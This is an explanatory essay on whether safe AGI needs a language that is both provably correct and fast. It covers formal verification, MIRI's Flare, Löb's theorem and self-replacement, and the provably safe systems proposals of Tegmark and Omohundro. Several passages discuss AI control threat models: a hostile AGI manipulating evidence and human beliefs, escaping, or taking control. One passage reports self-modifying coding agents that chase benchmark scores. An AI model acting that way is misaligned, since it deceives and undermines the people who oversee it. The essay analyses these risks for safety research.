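# Whether Safe AGI Requires a Programming Language That Is Both Verifiable and Fast

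## The question and the concepts behind it

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Engineers mostly reserve it for code in which a bug could do serious damage, such as cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels. Some people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans do, want such proofs about an AGI before anyone relies on it. Some of them conclude that safe AGI requires a programming language in which people can prove programs correct and whose programs run fast enough to use, and that no existing language offers both.

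The claim combines two questions. The first is whether code with a correctness proof can run about as fast as ordinary code. The second is whether an AGI would be safe if all its code had such a proof. Answering yes to the first would not settle the second. Today's leading AI systems get most of their behaviour from learned weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. Programmers don't write those numbers, so a bug-free program can still run a network that does harmful things.

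### A very small program and its proof

Most of the vocabulary fits on a function that returns the largest element of a list. Here it is in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with the claims one wants to prove about them:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |xs| ==> xs[j] <= m
{
  m := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
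  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= m
  {
    if xs[i] > m { m := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification, which states precisely what the program must do. Given a list with at least one element, the function must return a number `m` that is in the list, and no element of the list may be greater than `m`.

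The specification needs both `ensures` lines. Without the first, a function could return the sum of the elements' absolute values, since no element can exceed that sum. Without the second, it could return the first element. A machine would accept a correct proof for either function, because each satisfies its weakened specification.

Even the full specification has no limit on running time, so a version that waits a year before answering satisfies it. It also doesn't address whether the caller needed the largest element. That is easy to find out for a list of numbers, but writing down what one wants from an AGI may well be the hardest part of the job.

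The proof depends on the `invariant` lines. An invariant is a statement that holds each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that `m` is in the list and no element inspected so far is greater than `m`. It holds at the start, when the program has inspected only the first element and `m` is that element. If the invariant holds before the program inspects the next element, it also holds afterward. If that element is greater than `m`, it becomes the new `m`. It is in the list, and it is greater than every earlier element because the old `m` was at least as great as all of them. If the element is not greater, `m` stays the same and the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, the program has inspected the whole list, so `m` is in the list and no element of the list is greater than `m`, which is the specification.

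A test would have tried a few particular lists. The argument above covers all of them, however long.

### Who or what checks the argument

Dafny is a verifier based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the class of problem its solver works on. The programmer supplies code, a specification and invariants, which Dafny turns into logical formulas for the automatic solver. One of the formulas for `Largest` is, roughly, that if no inspected element exceeds `m` and the next element does, then after the replacement no inspected element exceeds the new `m`. The solver takes the negation of each formula and searches for values that make the negation true. If it proves that there are none, the formula holds for every list. If it stops without an answer, the programmer has to add a hint, and it is not always obvious which one. Verus is a similar tool for programs written in the language Rust.

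A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, leaves more of the work to its user. A person or an AI system builds the proof step by step, in this case by induction on the length of the list. A small core program, the proof checker, then confirms that each step follows by the rules of the logic. Finding a proof can take a great deal of ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, so the person who relies on the proof need not trust whoever produced it. The checker can be very small. The published summary of *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a verification process of just 300 lines of Python.

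Several proof assistants rest on dependent types. An ordinary type is a label such as "integer" or "list of integers", and a type checker rejects programs that mix them up. A dependent type can mention values, for instance "list of length n", and that is enough to express a whole specification. In Lean one can give the function this type:

`(xs : List Int) → xs ≠ [] → {m : Int // m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m}`

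Suppose a function's type requires it to take a list of integers and a proof that the list is not empty, and to return an integer `m` with a proof that `m` is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. A programmer who always returned the first element could not supply the proof that nothing exceeds it, so the type checker would reject the program. Checking the function's type therefore means checking its proof. The proof is not needed when the program runs, so the compiler can remove it. Removing proofs and other proof-only code before the program runs is called erasure.

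So far the proof concerns only source code, the text a programmer writes. A processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source, and a compiler is a large program with its own bugs. A faulty compiler could turn a correct `Largest` into a function that returns the smallest element. A verified compiler prevents such errors, because its makers have proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should.

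Even then something remains that people have to take on trust. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it claims to mean. For `Largest` it includes:

- the specification, which has to describe what the user wanted
- the proof checker, or with Dafny the much larger machinery of translator and solver
- the compiler, unless it is a verified one, and any unverified libraries
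- the model of the hardware, since a failing memory chip can change `m` after the program has computed it correctly

Verification therefore shrinks what has to be trusted, sometimes by a lot, and never to nothing.

### Three meanings of "fast"

Complaints that verified programming is slow can refer to running speed, checking speed or writing speed.

Running speed is how quickly the finished program does its work. `Largest` makes one comparison for each element after the first, and the proof adds no work because it is gone by the time the program runs. Other choices can slow a program down, such as using Dafny's `int`, which has no upper limit. This makes proofs easier, because a number can never grow too big for its type, but processors have built-in arithmetic only for fixed-width integers, and that arithmetic is faster. A programmer who wants the faster arithmetic has to change the types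 and prove that the counter `i` never overflows. The faster program can still be proved correct, but the proof is longer.

Checking speed is how quickly the machine can confirm the proof. The machine must check again whenever users change the code, but never while the program runs. Checking speed already shapes the design of ordinary languages. *The Agentic Mullet*, an essay from the venture investor Amplify Partners, explains that no automatic procedure can decide every property of every program, so a sound type checker, which never accepts a bad program, must reject some good ones. Designers can make it reject fewer, but checking then takes more computation, and they also want compilation to stay quick.

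Writing speed is how quickly people can produce the proof. `Largest` takes six extra lines, but proving a real system correct can take more work than writing it. Adam Chlipala, who works on machine-checked proofs at MIT, says in a recording from MIT CSAIL that earlier projects had proved particular programs correct, but somebody still had to write each program and a separate proof for it. He instead proved a whole family of programs correct at once and generated members of the family on demand, so that a user can pick a large prime number and get fast cryptographic code for it along with the proof. AI systems may reduce the work much further. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that they would make formal verification mainstream, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog.

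The argument about AGI concerns how fast programs run, so the effort of writing proofs doesn't bear on it, whether opponents point out that proofs are getting easier to write or supporters point out how many years some proof took. Still, anyone who wanted to build a large AI system this way would need programs that run fast and proofs that are quick to write and check. A language whose programs run at full speed is of little use to a team that waits a day for each proof check or needs ten years to write the proofs.

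### Where the claim comes from

The argument has no clear first author. Its parts are older than the whole, and the people who contributed them mostly wanted something else.

The earliest relevant project is Flare, a programming language that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to create. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to build a self-improving and friendly AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute launched Flare on 23 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. In KurzweilAI's launch report, *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky justified the project by saying that existing programming tools for AI were inadequate and that Flare would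 let an AI inspect and tinker with its own source code.

This proposal already assumed that a special kind of AI needs a special language, but the institute was not asking for proofs. Flare was to store both programs and data as trees in XML, a text format that allows notes to be added without disturbing the existing content. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how an AI might use this format to improve itself. It would read the notes attached to a function, change the code, run the result, catch any error that signalled a broken invariant, and measure the new version against a set of tests. An invariant here is a condition checked while the program runs. Applied to `Largest`, it would catch a wrong answer on the current list, but nobody would know whether the answer for the next list was right until the program processed that list.

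The institute was not asking for running speed either. *Goals of Flare* states that "Flare itself is not an optimized language" and defends that choice at length. It accepts a program that takes three times as many operations as necessary, provided one can buy more hardware and spread the work over it, because falling hardware prices eventually offset any constant factor. The designers did not accept computing requirements that grow faster than the problem. Anyone who argues today that a proof language must also be fast has to explain why this reasoning fails. It is not obviously wrong, though a factor of three matters more to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

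The institute also hedged on whether it would use Flare. Its project overview (Singularity Institute (2001)) said the first prototype would probably have to be in Python, with a switch to Flare as soon as possible. Before the launch, Yudkowsky wrote in *PROJ: Flare*, a message to a mailing list, that the project would "almost certainly want to drop into C++ eventually", presumably for speed. Timelines Wiki describes Flare as a language for AI development and safety, but the institute's own documents say little about safety and far more about introspection and making programmers' lives easier. *Goals of Flare* even includes an estimate that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, or perhaps 97 per cent, is cognitive science and has very little to do with programming languages.

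Later discussion in the same circle pushed that estimate further. One forum commenter recalled an early preference for Java, which had been expected to be reasonably fast and to run on many processors inside a tight sandbox, and which he preferred above all because it was not C++. He had since concluded that anyone who can write an AI can write the code parts in C, because AI is not a coding problem. This comes close to denying the claim about languages, but the same exchange also contains a prediction close to it, that some complicated algorithms would have to run fast with reproducible results and that the AI would have to prove things about that code. The commenter still expected low-level code to be a small part of what humans contributed.

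MIRI returned to programming languages around 2018. That November, it announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prolific author of libraries for Haskell, a functional language (one whose programs consist mainly of mathematical functions). MIRI said its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, the branch of logic from which dependent types come. The stated worry was that the building blocks of AI are not transparent enough for future engineers to reason about. Kmett would spend part of his time on his own project, a language and tools to help people write very complex programs "with known desirable properties".

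The announcement does not support reading the whole argument into that phrase, since MIRI described Kmett's project as independent of its research directions and outside its core focus. In an interview for Serokell's *Functional Futures*, a podcast on functional programming, Kmett discussed coda, the dependently typed language he worked on at MIRI. He wanted something that feels like Haskell to write in, and that a programmer can then refine bit by bit until it gives the confidence of a program in Coq or Agda (another dependently typed language). His complaint about the existing languages concerned the speed of writing programs. He said they stop the programmer at every step to get the types right and require holding too many things in one's head. In the same interview he admired Rust for its efficiency at run time, because its compiler can often represent a value that may be missing without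 using any extra memory, but he did not connect this with AI.

Neither the announcement nor the interview contains the claim that safe AGI needs a language both provable and fast. About sixteen months into the job, Kmett wrote in a forum comment that MIRI had given him a lot of latitude in choosing what to work on, and that he had been to perhaps eight or ten of its workshops on AI risk, partly to learn how to talk about the subject. One participant in such a workshop remembered Kmett's conversation there as being about Haskell and programming language theory, not AI. MIRI's recruiter disputed other parts of that participant's account, and it gives no ground for crediting Kmett with the argument. MIRI's interest in programming language theory seems to have faded afterwards. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* describes an advertisement for a type theorist that was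 still on MIRI's website, with a note at the bottom that MIRI was not actively seeking to fill the post.

People who discuss AI safety online have put the question more directly. One asked what guarantees a language would have to provide if somebody managed to design a provably safe AI, such as preventing the program from overwriting the memory that holds its own reward function. One reply wished for a blend of Coq, Rust and Liquid Haskell, which is about as close as these discussions come to the full argument. Magmide, an unfinished project to combine proofs and low-level machine code in one language, has a similar aim for software in general.

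The demand for proofs about AI has a separate history, in which programming languages play a smaller part. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach to a 2013 paper by Omohundro on autonomous technology and a 2018 conference lecture by Tegmark titled "Intelligible Intelligence". They begin with safety engineering, modeling what an adversary can do, what the harm would be, and what in the surrounding system makes the harm possible. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes extracting a trained neural network's knowledge into ordinary code, which could then be verified with Lean. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract this way grows as the network becomes more intelligent. If he is right, speed would matter a great deal, because the extracted program would have to do the work the network does now.

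## The argument step by step, and the objections in principle

Put together from the pieces that different people have contributed, the argument for a new language runs as follows:

1. An AGI's errors may be irreversible, so testing is not enough.
2. Only proof gives enough assurance.
3. Developers have to do the proof in, or about, the language they write the system in.
4. A slow safe system loses to a fast unsafe one.
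5. No existing language offers both proof and speed.

Therefore anyone who wants a safe AGI must first build a language that offers both.

The premise about irreversible errors supports the premise that only proof gives enough assurance, and the conclusion could survive without it if there were another reason to require proof. The conclusion depends on all the other premises. If good testing gave enough assurance, developers could write an AGI in any language they liked. If they could prove things about a program in any language, they would not need a special one. If slowness did no harm, they could use one of today's proof assistants. And if some language already offered both proof and speed, nobody would have to build one. Whether such a language exists is a question of fact, but the other premises are open to argument in principle.

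The argument also tacitly assumes that there is a precise definition of a safe AGI, which any proof of safety would need. Without such a definition, premise 2 would imply that nobody can have enough assurance about an AGI written in any language, so a new language would not help.

### Whether anything short of proof is enough

Few people would deny that an AGI's errors *may* be irreversible, but it is less clear that this makes testing insufficient. A bridge collapse is irreversible for the people on the bridge, and engineers still build bridges without machine-checked proofs. They can do so partly because other engineers survive to learn from a collapse. An AGI that took control away from people might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

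In an online discussion, Omohundro gave another reason to distrust tests. He wrote that if the inputs a system receives in use resemble those in the tests, the test results show how often it will fail. An attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't resemble them. If a program fails on one input in a billion, ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker looking for that input needs to find it only once to make the program fail.

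In *Provably safe systems*, he and Tegmark go further, arguing that proof is the only path to an AGI that people can control. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, and a checker can confirm a proof with little computation, whoever wrote it. They want hardware that runs code only if it carries a proof that it meets the relevant specification. In one of their examples, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Proof requirements could stop them at every stage, because the design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not work without a proof of safety.

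Their main argument that no other approach will work relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer also has only finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

This is right for a completely described finite machine, and it doesn't even require Gödel, because listing every state the machine can reach and checking each one would be a proof. But the list can be very long. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safety property can therefore be true and provable in principle even though nobody will ever find a proof short enough to write down. Failing to find a proof is not evidence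 of a flaw, and an attacker has the same enormous space to search. The argument also applies only to the machine as described, and the real machine may differ.

Their other argument is that even if unproven infrastructure happened to be safe, people would have to decide whether to rely on it, and a hostile AGI could manipulate both the evidence and their beliefs. A checked proof is much harder to fake. *Provably safe systems* puts the world's output in 2023 at $105 trillion and asks whether survival is worth $1 trillion of it, or $50 trillion. The argument about manipulation seems stronger than the one from Gödel, although an AGI could also manipulate the people who write the specification.

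In August 2024 a critic published a long objection to the step from programs to the physical world, arguing that proofs are about systems of symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the design of a landing computer was free of bugs for every permitted input, but this did not show that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis programming errors account for only about a fifth of the risk.

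Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does to a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are also missing. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, somebody would still have to check that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof.

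The critic accepted that AI would help people find proofs, so the two sides disagree mostly about whether AI will also supply the models and the data. Tegmark and Omohundro concede in *Provably safe systems* that an AI may have to reach AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late.

Omohundro replied that one can often prove something about a physical system without simulating it. For example, a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k* has constant energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², so its distance *x* from the rest position can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*).

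He agreed that nobody can yet compute which DNA sequences are harmful. His synthesiser would instead refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that had approved it, and the proof would show that nobody could make the hardware skip the check. This is much more feasible, but the approving body would still have to judge which sequences are harmful, and the proof wouldn't cover that judgement. It also weakens the case for a new language, because a program that checks signatures is small and does so little work that its speed hardly matters.

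He also used bridges as an example. Engineers have design rules that work, and an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows them. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants engineers to prove that a design is safe against every action available to a specified class of attackers.

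A lot therefore depends on the specified class. In an attack called Rowhammer, which Omohundro cites, a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until nearby bits flip, and the attacker can use this to extract cryptographic keys. A proof about the digital circuit would not have prevented it, because in the usual digital model a bit changes only when something writes to it. Omohundro concludes that engineers must also model the electronics, but a sceptic would conclude that there will always be another layer missing from the model.

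None of this shows that proof is useless against an AGI, and even the critic wants people to keep verifying code. But premise 2 makes the stronger claim that nothing except proof gives enough assurance. The best available proofs cover a program, or a lock on a machine, and leave the rest to judgement and experiment. If judgement and experiment are good enough for the rest, someone has to explain why they could never be good enough for the program. The best explanation is that an attacker can search a program for weaknesses millions of times faster than a human tester, which makes proof very valuable for code that attackers can reach but doesn't make it the only acceptable evidence everywhere.

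### Whether the proof depends on the language

The words "in, or about" in premise 3 cover two claims. The weaker is that a proof about a program has to refer to what the program does, so the language must have a precise mathematical meaning. This is hard to dispute, but one can give such a meaning to C or machine code. The argument for a new language depends on the stronger claim that the proof has to be written in a language designed for proving.

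One participant in the online discussion about which guarantees a language would have to provide for a provably safe AI rejected the stronger claim. The participant argued that people can write provably correct programs in C, as long as they prove that they are doing something sensible each time they take a risk such as following a pointer (a stored memory address).

In C, `Largest` would receive the address of the first element and the number of elements. The proof would have to establish everything in the Dafny version, and also that the program may read all those memory locations and that the index never runs past the last one. The participant expected mature tools to prove 99 per cent of these extra obligations automatically. A safer language would remove them altogether, but they are few compared with what must be proved about the algorithms of a large system. The participant therefore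 expected language safety to be no more than "a rounding error".

The same participant granted that the tools were incomplete. Proof systems worked well for functions on the tidy data that mathematicians like, but poorly for most other uses of software. The forecast applies once the techniques exist, and until then a good choice of language may save a lot of work. But that choice only speeds up writing, and the benefit shrinks as AI systems take over writing proofs.

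The plan in *Provably safe systems* fits the weaker claim. Its steps are to discover the algorithm, write a specification, generate code that meets the specification, and generate a proof that it does. The plan doesn't include designing a language, and hardware that checks proofs could accept code written in any language with precisely defined semantics.

Another participant in the online discussion thought the language could be key after all, because a self-improving AI would have to prove that its new version pursues the same goals as the old one. They wanted a language that tightly restricts changing data in place and sets limits on memory and computing that a tool could check in advance, and they wished for the blend of Coq, Rust and Liquid Haskell mentioned earlier.

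### Self-improvement and Löb's theorem

Self-improvement is probably the strongest argument for requiring proof, because an AI that rewrites itself repeatedly has to keep its goals intact through every change. Suppose each change independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting those goals. After a billion changes, the chance that they are still intact is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37 per cent. One contributor to a related discussion argued that a mind could reach the necessary confidence in most such changes only with formally verified proofs.

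MIRI worked on this problem for several years. In 2015 it published a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on reliable reasoning for self-improving agents, which it announced in *New report* (2015). The difficulty comes from logic and appears even in a very simple setting.

Suppose an AI called A takes an action only after proving, in some logic T, that the action is safe. A wants to build a more capable successor, B, that follows the same rule. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because B will meet situations A can't foresee. Instead, A would like to reason that B acts only when T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that whatever B does is therefore safe.

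The problem is the claim that whatever T proves is true. For a particular statement φ, this means "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, if T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can prove that sentence only if it can already prove φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency:

- Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
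- Add to T the assumption that φ is false, and call the result T*. Then T* proves that T does not prove φ.
- T* is consistent exactly when T does not prove φ, since a contradiction from "not φ" amounts to a proof of φ. So T* proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

So A can conclude "if B proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that A can already prove safe itself, in which case A hardly needs B. Researchers can't repair T by adding the claim that everything the enlarged logic proves is true. The enlarged logic would then prove "if this logic proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove 0 = 1. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

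A could avoid this problem by using a stronger logic that can prove T reliable, and having B use T. But B's successor would then have to use a logic weaker than T, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on this in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They started from an existing description of HOL inside HOL. Inner HOL is the logic being described, and outer HOL is the logic used to prove things about it. They wanted to prove in outer HOL that "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

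Gödel's theorem makes this impossible without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is the size of an uncountable set too large to build from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of one of them or by joining together fewer of them than it has members. Set theorists have long studied this assumption, but the usual axioms of mathematics do not prove it, if they are consistent. With it, outer HOL can construct a mathematical world in which the axioms of inner HOL hold. An earlier result shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every such world. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement and produces a proof that it means the same in this world as it does outside, which gives them the sentence they wanted.

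This works only once, because inner HOL lacks the extra assumption, so a successor that reasons in inner HOL cannot repeat the trick. Their example of why this matters is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. A simple safeguard is to require a proof that the new version is safe and to check that the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, has not changed. The designers then have to justify the checker only once. If updates may also change the replacement mechanism, the justification has to hold each time it is reused.

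Their solution counts down the remaining updates. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. Let L(*t*) be the assumption that there are at least *t* inaccessible cardinals. The system accepts a new version *v* only with a proof that, for every *t*, L(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*). Fallenstein and Kumar prove that if such a proof exists, then for every *t*, L(*t* + 1) implies Safe(*t*, *v*). Trusting the proof therefore requires assuming one more cardinal than the proof itself does. But a new version has one fewer update to get through, so it needs one fewer cardinal, and it can use the same reasoning about its own successor. The original system has to assume L(*t*) for every *t*, which is a strong assumption but not an unusual one for set theorists to study.

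So Löb's theorem allows verified self-replacement, but only if the people who build the first version assume something stronger than any later version can prove. This is still far from a verified self-improving AI. "Safe" in the paper is a placeholder for any property of two numbers, such as *v* not being equal to *t* + 1. In *New paper* (2015), MIRI described toy agents inside HOL as the next goal and reported that implementation had revealed difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious.

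Löb's theorem applies to any consistent logic that includes enough arithmetic, so a new language would face the same obstacle, however fast its programs ran. The progress so far came from a stronger assumption in an existing proof assistant. A system can also improve in less demanding ways. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, accepts a new version of its own proof checker if someone proves that the old version could have proved everything the new one accepts. This lets the checker improve without anyone having to trust a stronger logic.

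Developers of self-improving systems have mostly relied on benchmarks rather than proof. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that recent coding agents that edit their own code favour versions that score higher on software engineering benchmarks. They find that a high score is a poor guide even to whether a version will produce good successors. These benchmarks do not test a system's goals at all. Those who demand proof can fairly cite this as the danger they have in mind, and their opponents can reply that self-improvement is already happening without such proof.

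### What Rice's theorem and its relatives forbid

People sometimes object that computer science has already shown the enterprise to be impossible. They usually have in mind the halting problem or its generalisation, Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

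Suppose such a procedure existed for the property "returns the largest element of every non-empty list". Given any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P and then does what `Largest` does. The new program has the property exactly when P stops. The procedure would therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

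The theorem is about a single procedure that works for all programs. A particular program can still have a proof, as `Largest` does, and a verifier may stop without an answer. Omohundro made the same point in his replies to the critic. He doesn't want to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems so that verification succeeds. For example, nobody can predict how long some searches will take, but a programmer can set a time limit and prove that the program does something safe when time runs out.

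Some programs do have properties that T cannot prove, though engineers rarely need such programs. For example, if T is consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in T and stops when it finds one will run forever, but T cannot prove that it will.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. This sounds much worse, but it depends on how they define these terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

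The simplest version of their proof concerns a system A that takes a program and judges whether it is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Consider a program P that asks A about P itself:

```
program P:
  if A(P) = "well-behaved":
    loop forever
  otherwise:
    stop
```

If A answered "well-behaved", P would run for ever and the answer would be false. So a safe A never gives that answer, and P stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that P is well-behaved. A can never give the correct answer, so by their definition A is not an AGI. Retraining A to handle P doesn't help, because that produces a new system, A′, and one can write a new P about A′.

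Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to finding routes through a network, and to systems that give probabilities. They also have a version with a time limit. For any number of steps, there is a question that a human can settle with a short proof but that A cannot settle without running for almost that many steps.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't use "safe" and "AGI" the way most people do. Safety here means truthfulness, so a system that gave a terrorist accurate instructions would count as safe, while one that made a harmless arithmetic error would not. A system that fails a single puzzle about itself doesn't count as an AGI, even if it outperforms humans at everything else. The human has an advantage in that puzzle only because they assume that A is safe. Löb's theorem creates a similar gap between outer and inner HOL, where someone outside a system can use an assumption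 about it that the system cannot use about itself.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may be enough for practical purposes and that a system under their limits could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that a general-purpose system might well face questions about itself. Even if it does, declining to answer one is not dangerous. Their theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular AGI's program meets a particular specification.

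### Whether slow and safe loses

The argument gives only one reason for wanting speed, which is that a slow safe system loses to a fast unsafe one. This is plausible if developers are racing and nothing stops the unsafe ones, but it also depends on how much slower the safe system is. If a developer spends a billion dollars on computing, a program that takes 10 per cent longer needs about $100 million of extra hardware, which a careful company might pay for safety. A program that takes a hundred times as long needs about $100 billion. Much of the disagreement about slow languages is over where their slowdown lies between these two cases.

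The premise also fails if somebody keeps the unsafe system from running. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect ordinary regulation to withstand competitive pressure, but in *Provably safe systems* they propose a law that hardware would enforce. Makers of sufficiently powerful chips would have to ensure that their chips run only code that comes with a proof that it complies with the safety standards, much as American drug companies must satisfy the regulator before selling a new drug. A slow safe system would then compete only with other safe systems. A fast language would still be convenient, but safety would no longer depend on it. However, getting every chipmaker to comply may be harder than designing a language.

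*Provably safe systems* also questions whether safe systems would be slower. It attributes the success of neural networks to the way they learn. A small change to a network's weights makes a small change to its behaviour, so training can improve it gradually, whereas a search through possible programs can't rely on small changes having small effects. The paper argues that a trained network is only one of many ways to carry out its computation, and that ordinary code that did the same thing should run about as fast. Its evidence that such code might even run faster is that older methods beat networks at filling in values between known points when there are few dimensions. This doesn't show that ordinary code could replace a large language model, whose behaviour is in its learned weights and for which nobody has an equivalent ordinary program.

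The participant who hoped for a blend of Coq, Rust and Liquid Haskell also wanted code in the new language to be easy to write, since otherwise projects to build an unfriendly AI would win. If the race is so close that slower programs lose it, a fast language will probably not be enough, because developers would also lose time writing specifications and proofs and waiting for somebody to finish the language.

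### What there is to prove

Even if somebody builds a language in which proofs are easy and programs run fast, the developers of an AGI still have to write down the statement they want to prove, and a proof establishes only that statement. If the specification of `Largest` had left out one line, a function that returns the first element of the list would have satisfied it. The specification for an AGI might leave out something nobody has thought of yet.

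Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In *Provably safe systems* they write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. But a proof checker cannot use these English phrases until somebody has defined "escape" for every computer and person the system might deal with. Tegmark and Omohundro know this is hard. They set aside the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with properties that people can state exactly, such as the requirement that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials.

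Even in software, the harder kind of property is difficult to define. Someone replying to Omohundro asked how to specify that a program will never set off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. Proving that the program does what its designers intended wouldn't be enough, because one would have to describe every way the rest of the world can go wrong. One could instead prove that the program never affects anything outside itself, but such a program would be useless.

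*Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 essay by Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, met the same objection. A commenter with experience in cryptography asked whether anyone could formalise human values or the desirable properties of a society, since cryptographers had needed decades to settle the definitions of concepts that seemed much simpler. Omohundro answered that one could start by proving that mechanisms such as voting rules and prediction markets do what their designers intend. The commenter replied that this was feasible but much less ambitious, and did nothing about AI-created bioweapons. Omohundro said the more advanced solutions would be impossible without this first stage.

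Another commenter on *Provably Safe AI* argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine. As an exercise, the commenter suggested writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking a scientist's research on preventing them. The commenter had turned down an offer to co-author a larger group's proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The commenter thought the model and the specification both had problems that would be fatal in practice, and preferred to combine formal verification with experiments.

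The same commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against one of the essay's more modest projects, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. The commenter predicted that by the end of 2026 either nobody would have tried to make one, the design or manufacture would have failed, or somebody would have picked the lock. "Nobody can open this lock without the key" is about as simple as a safety requirement gets, but it still depends on a list of everything a burglar might do.

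Nobody in these exchanges formally defined "safe" for an AGI. Participants stated requirements only for parts of such a system: that a program never overwrites a certain file, that a machine refuses unsigned instructions, that a stranger cannot log in. It makes sense to ask for a language that offers both proof and speed for parts like these, because developers know what they would prove in it.

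## Language design: why proof languages tend to run slowly and how some avoid it

Premise 5 of the argument, that no existing language offers both proof and speed, is hard to judge without knowing why proof languages tend to be slow. They are slow mostly because their designers chose definitions that are easy to reason about but inefficient for a processor to run. The proofs themselves cause little of the slowness, since a compiler can usually remove them.

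### Numbers as chains

In Lean, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so three is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. This suits proofs because there are only two cases. To prove that *n* < *n* + 1 for every *n*, one proves it for zero and proves that if it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. The same law fails for a processor's unsigned 64-bit integers, because adding 1 to the largest of them, 2⁶⁴ − 1, gives 0.

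Taken literally, the definition makes every number a chain of memory cells, each holding the address of the next. Addition works through the second number one successor at a time:

- *n* + 0 = *n*
- *n* + succ(*m*) = succ(*n* + *m*)

To add 1,000,003 and 999,998 this way, a program strips 999,998 successors off the second number and adds the same number to the first. Each step follows an address and writes a new cell. A cell takes at least one 8-byte word, so the two numbers take up about 16 megabytes and the sum needs another 8. At an optimistic billion steps per second, the addition takes a millisecond. A 3 GHz processor does it with one instruction in a third of a nanosecond, about three million times faster.

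Multiplying two numbers near one million is worse, because it takes about a million additions of a million steps each. At the same speed, that would take 17 minutes, and the answer would fill 8 terabytes.

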